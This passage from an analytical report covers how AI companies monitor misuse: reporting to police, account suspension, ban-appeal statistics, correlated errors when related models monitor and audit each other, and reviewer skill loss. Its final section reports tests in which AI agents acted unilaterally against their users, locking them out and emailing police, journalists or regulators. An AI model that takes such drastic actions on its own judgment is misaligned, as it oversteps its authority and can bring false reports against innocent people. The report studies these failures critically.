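All these results assume that the police choose alerts at random, but the company could pass on the danger score that the monitor gives each alert. In the earlier ranking example, 55 of the 95 highest-scoring alerts were true, so police who followed up on the top 100 would reach about 56 true cases. If reviewers also started with the highest scores, they would read about 79 true alerts, and about 57 of those would reach the police. The two designs would then be almost equally good at finding dangerous users. The main difference would be that officers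 would visit 44 harmless people a day without reviewers and 7 with them.

A company could also use automatic reporting only as a fallback, for alerts that are still unopened shortly before the deadline. Without any ranking, this would add 17 true reports and 40 false ones to those from reviewers. The police would receive 113 reports, follow up on 100 and reach about 58 true cases, more than with either of the original designs. They would also visit about 42 harmless people. The fallback would be most useful in cases like that of the warehouse worker, who has named a day, because software can calculate when waiting any longer would be too late.

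The invented company makes far more reports than any real AI company is known to make. Sending the police 285 alerts a day would amount to about 26,000 reports a quarter, around 130 times the number of referrals OpenAI announced for the third quarter of 2026. American police might also need a warrant to open messages that no employee had read, and in that case they could follow up fewer of the automatic reports.

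### Automatic suspension

Suspending an account takes no police time, and the company can reverse it. If the invented company suspended every flagged user at once, all 85 dangerous users would lose access within minutes, including the 17 whose alerts nobody opens in time. This would be most effective against people who need the model's help, such as someone writing malware.

Automatic suspension would also lock out 200 harmless people a day. If each suspension lasted until a reviewer had checked it, a 7.5-day queue would keep about 1,500 harmless people locked out at any one time. A fixed 24-hour suspension would reduce that to 200, but would let dangerous users back in before anyone had read their messages.

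Suspending a user also stops the company from seeing what he writes next. If the warehouse worker lost his account on Tuesday night, nobody would see what he would have written on Wednesday and Thursday. He might have named the door he planned to use, or written that he had given up the idea. He would also know from the suspension that someone had noticed. More cautious replies, like those OpenAI has announced, avoid this problem but leave a possibly dangerous user with access to the model.

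#### What ban figures show

Anthropic's published figures give some idea of how often bans get reversed.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

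In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months but overturned about 25 times as many bans. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, at about 3.5%, so the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. The company may have made more mistakes, become more willing to correct them, or banned a different mix of users.

The figures may not all count the same things. Anthropic (2025) described its bans from late 2024 and the first half of 2025 as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of its commercial and consumer terms and its rules on supported countries.

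Many of the banned users were probably not dangerous. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian trade press article, reports an estimate by the newspaper Vedomosti that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came from people who broke its access rules, for example by reselling access or using Claude in unsupported countries. Vedomosti based the estimate on documents Anthropic had prepared for its stock market listing.

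ITHome's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not published a full breakdown of its reasons for banning accounts. It also relays user complaints, including one about an account that Anthropic closed 15 minutes after registration, before its owner had sent a message. If that is true, a monitor that reads conversations can't have caused the ban. The 42,000 bans overturned on appeal therefore don't measure the errors of Anthropic's misuse monitoring.

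#### Why successful appeals understate mistakes

Even if every ban were for misuse, the number of overturned bans would leave out most mistakes. A wrongful ban enters the count only if the user appeals and the company accepts the appeal:

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows the two shares. The table applies invented ones to the 42,000 bans it overturned in the first half of 2026.

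| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 80% | about 260,000 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 50% | about 1.7 million | 15% |

The published number is consistent with an error rate of one ban in 270 or one in seven. Anthropic could find out which is closer by having people review a random sample of bans, whether or not the users appealed.

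A company can reject a justified appeal. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, rvarella asked about a bug that had reportedly closed accounts while OpenAI rejected appeals without explanation. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, acknowledged that "a known issue" had closed some accounts by mistake. A user whose appeal OpenAI rejected during that period would count as correctly banned.

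Users who get their accounts back without appealing may also be missing from the count. In June 2026, OpenAI was restoring accounts that a bug had wrongly suspended, and most affected users could expect to regain access automatically, according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*. Automatic decisions carry a particular risk because a software bug can lock out thousands of people before anyone notices, while a careless reviewer makes mistakes one at a time.

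A ban overturned on appeal may still have been correct. In the Jane Doe case, OpenAI allegedly restored the account of a man whom police later arrested. If restoring it was a mistake, counting overturned bans as false positives would misclassify a correct ban.

### When one family of models does every job

Companies often use related models for several stages. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's systems for detecting and acting on violations run on specially prompted or trained versions of Claude. If one version flags a conversation, another summarises it and a third judges the summary, all three may make the same mistake.

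The effect depends on what the company uses the extra models for. Suppose a monitor and two further models each flag 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones, and the company acts only when all three flag a case.

| | Unrelated errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases that pass all three checks | 73% | 90% |
| Harmless cases that pass all three checks | 0.1% | 10% |
| Dangerous cases that both the monitor and a later audit by another model miss | 1% | 10% |

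If the three models make identical errors, they lose fewer dangerous cases, because the second and third drop only those the first missed. But they also let through 100 times as many harmless ones. If the first model wrongly flags a novelist's questions about rifles, the other two do too, so the extra checks don't prevent any false alarms.

The audit in the last row is more worrying because the company wouldn't notice if it failed. If the auditing model has the same blind spots as the monitor, it finds nothing in the unflagged conversations, and the company concludes that its monitor misses almost no one.

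Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. Using a second judge from a different developer should therefore help less than a company might hope.

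These were mostly test questions with fixed answers, so the 60% doesn't show how often models would misread the same threat. A company could measure that by giving several models the same seeded cases and counting the ones they all miss. It could also combine methods that work differently, as Anthropic does with its probe and separate classifier.

People are a useful check because they tend to make different mistakes from models. They lose that advantage if they read only a model's summary or tend to defer to its verdict.

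#### Losing practice

Reviewers may also get worse at judging threats as software closes more alerts and leaves them fewer to practice on. Anthropic's staff read about 50 transcripts a week from its internal agents, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues compiled. If ten people shared that work, each would read one transcript per working day. If a company monitored its customers this way, its reviewers could hardly take over when the software failed.

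Evidence that skills can fade comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

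A company could keep its reviewers in practice by regularly giving them complete conversations without a score or summary. Seeded cases would suit this well, because the company knows the right answers and can tell reviewers when they miss something. The time this takes would reduce the savings from automation.

### Models that contact the authorities themselves

In the reports to police described so far, a monitor flagged the user and employees decided what to do. An AI agent that can send email could bypass both the monitor and the employees by writing to the police while working for the user. The agent itself would gather the information, judge it, choose the response and carry it out.

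Anthropic found similar behaviour when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Testers put the model in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it control of a computer and told it to take initiative. The company's system card reports that the model often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one test, it wrote to American regulators about an invented drug company that had falsified clinical trial results.

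*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) tested models from several developers on a range of staged misconduct. Some model families reported the misconduct to outsiders far more often than others. Instructions to act morally made reports much more common. Reports were less common when the task was more complex, or when the models had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow.

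These findings are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on such reports, because whether the police heard about a crime would depend on which model the user had chosen, the wording of its instructions and how much other work it had. The tests also mainly concerned misconduct at work, so they don't show whether a model would report the warehouse worker, or how often it would report a novelist by mistake.

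The main argument for letting models report misuse is speed. An agent that sees a user preparing an attack for the same evening could alert the police within seconds, while an alert to the company might wait in a queue until morning. A model can also report misuse where no monitor reads the traffic, for example on a customer's own computers.

A model knows little about the situation outside its conversation. It can't phone a witness or easily tell whether a document is genuine, and it may not have access to the user's earlier chats. Someone who wanted to harass a neighbour could give an agent forged messages in the neighbour's name, and the agent's report could bring armed police to the neighbour's house. The company might not learn of the report until the police called.

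Both large developers currently tell their models not to report misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that such reporting could be justified in principle if the misconduct is severe. For now, though, it wants Claude to essentially rule it out, because it doesn't consider Claude's judgment good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still object or refuse to continue.

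OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a similar rule. The 2025 version lists whistleblowing and vigilantism among the goals that a model must not pursue on its own. Models follow these rules only as far as training succeeds, and the rules don't apply to models from other developers. A business that builds its own agent could also give it a tool for contacting the police and instructions to use it. The agent would then be following instructions, and the business would be responsible for any false reports.
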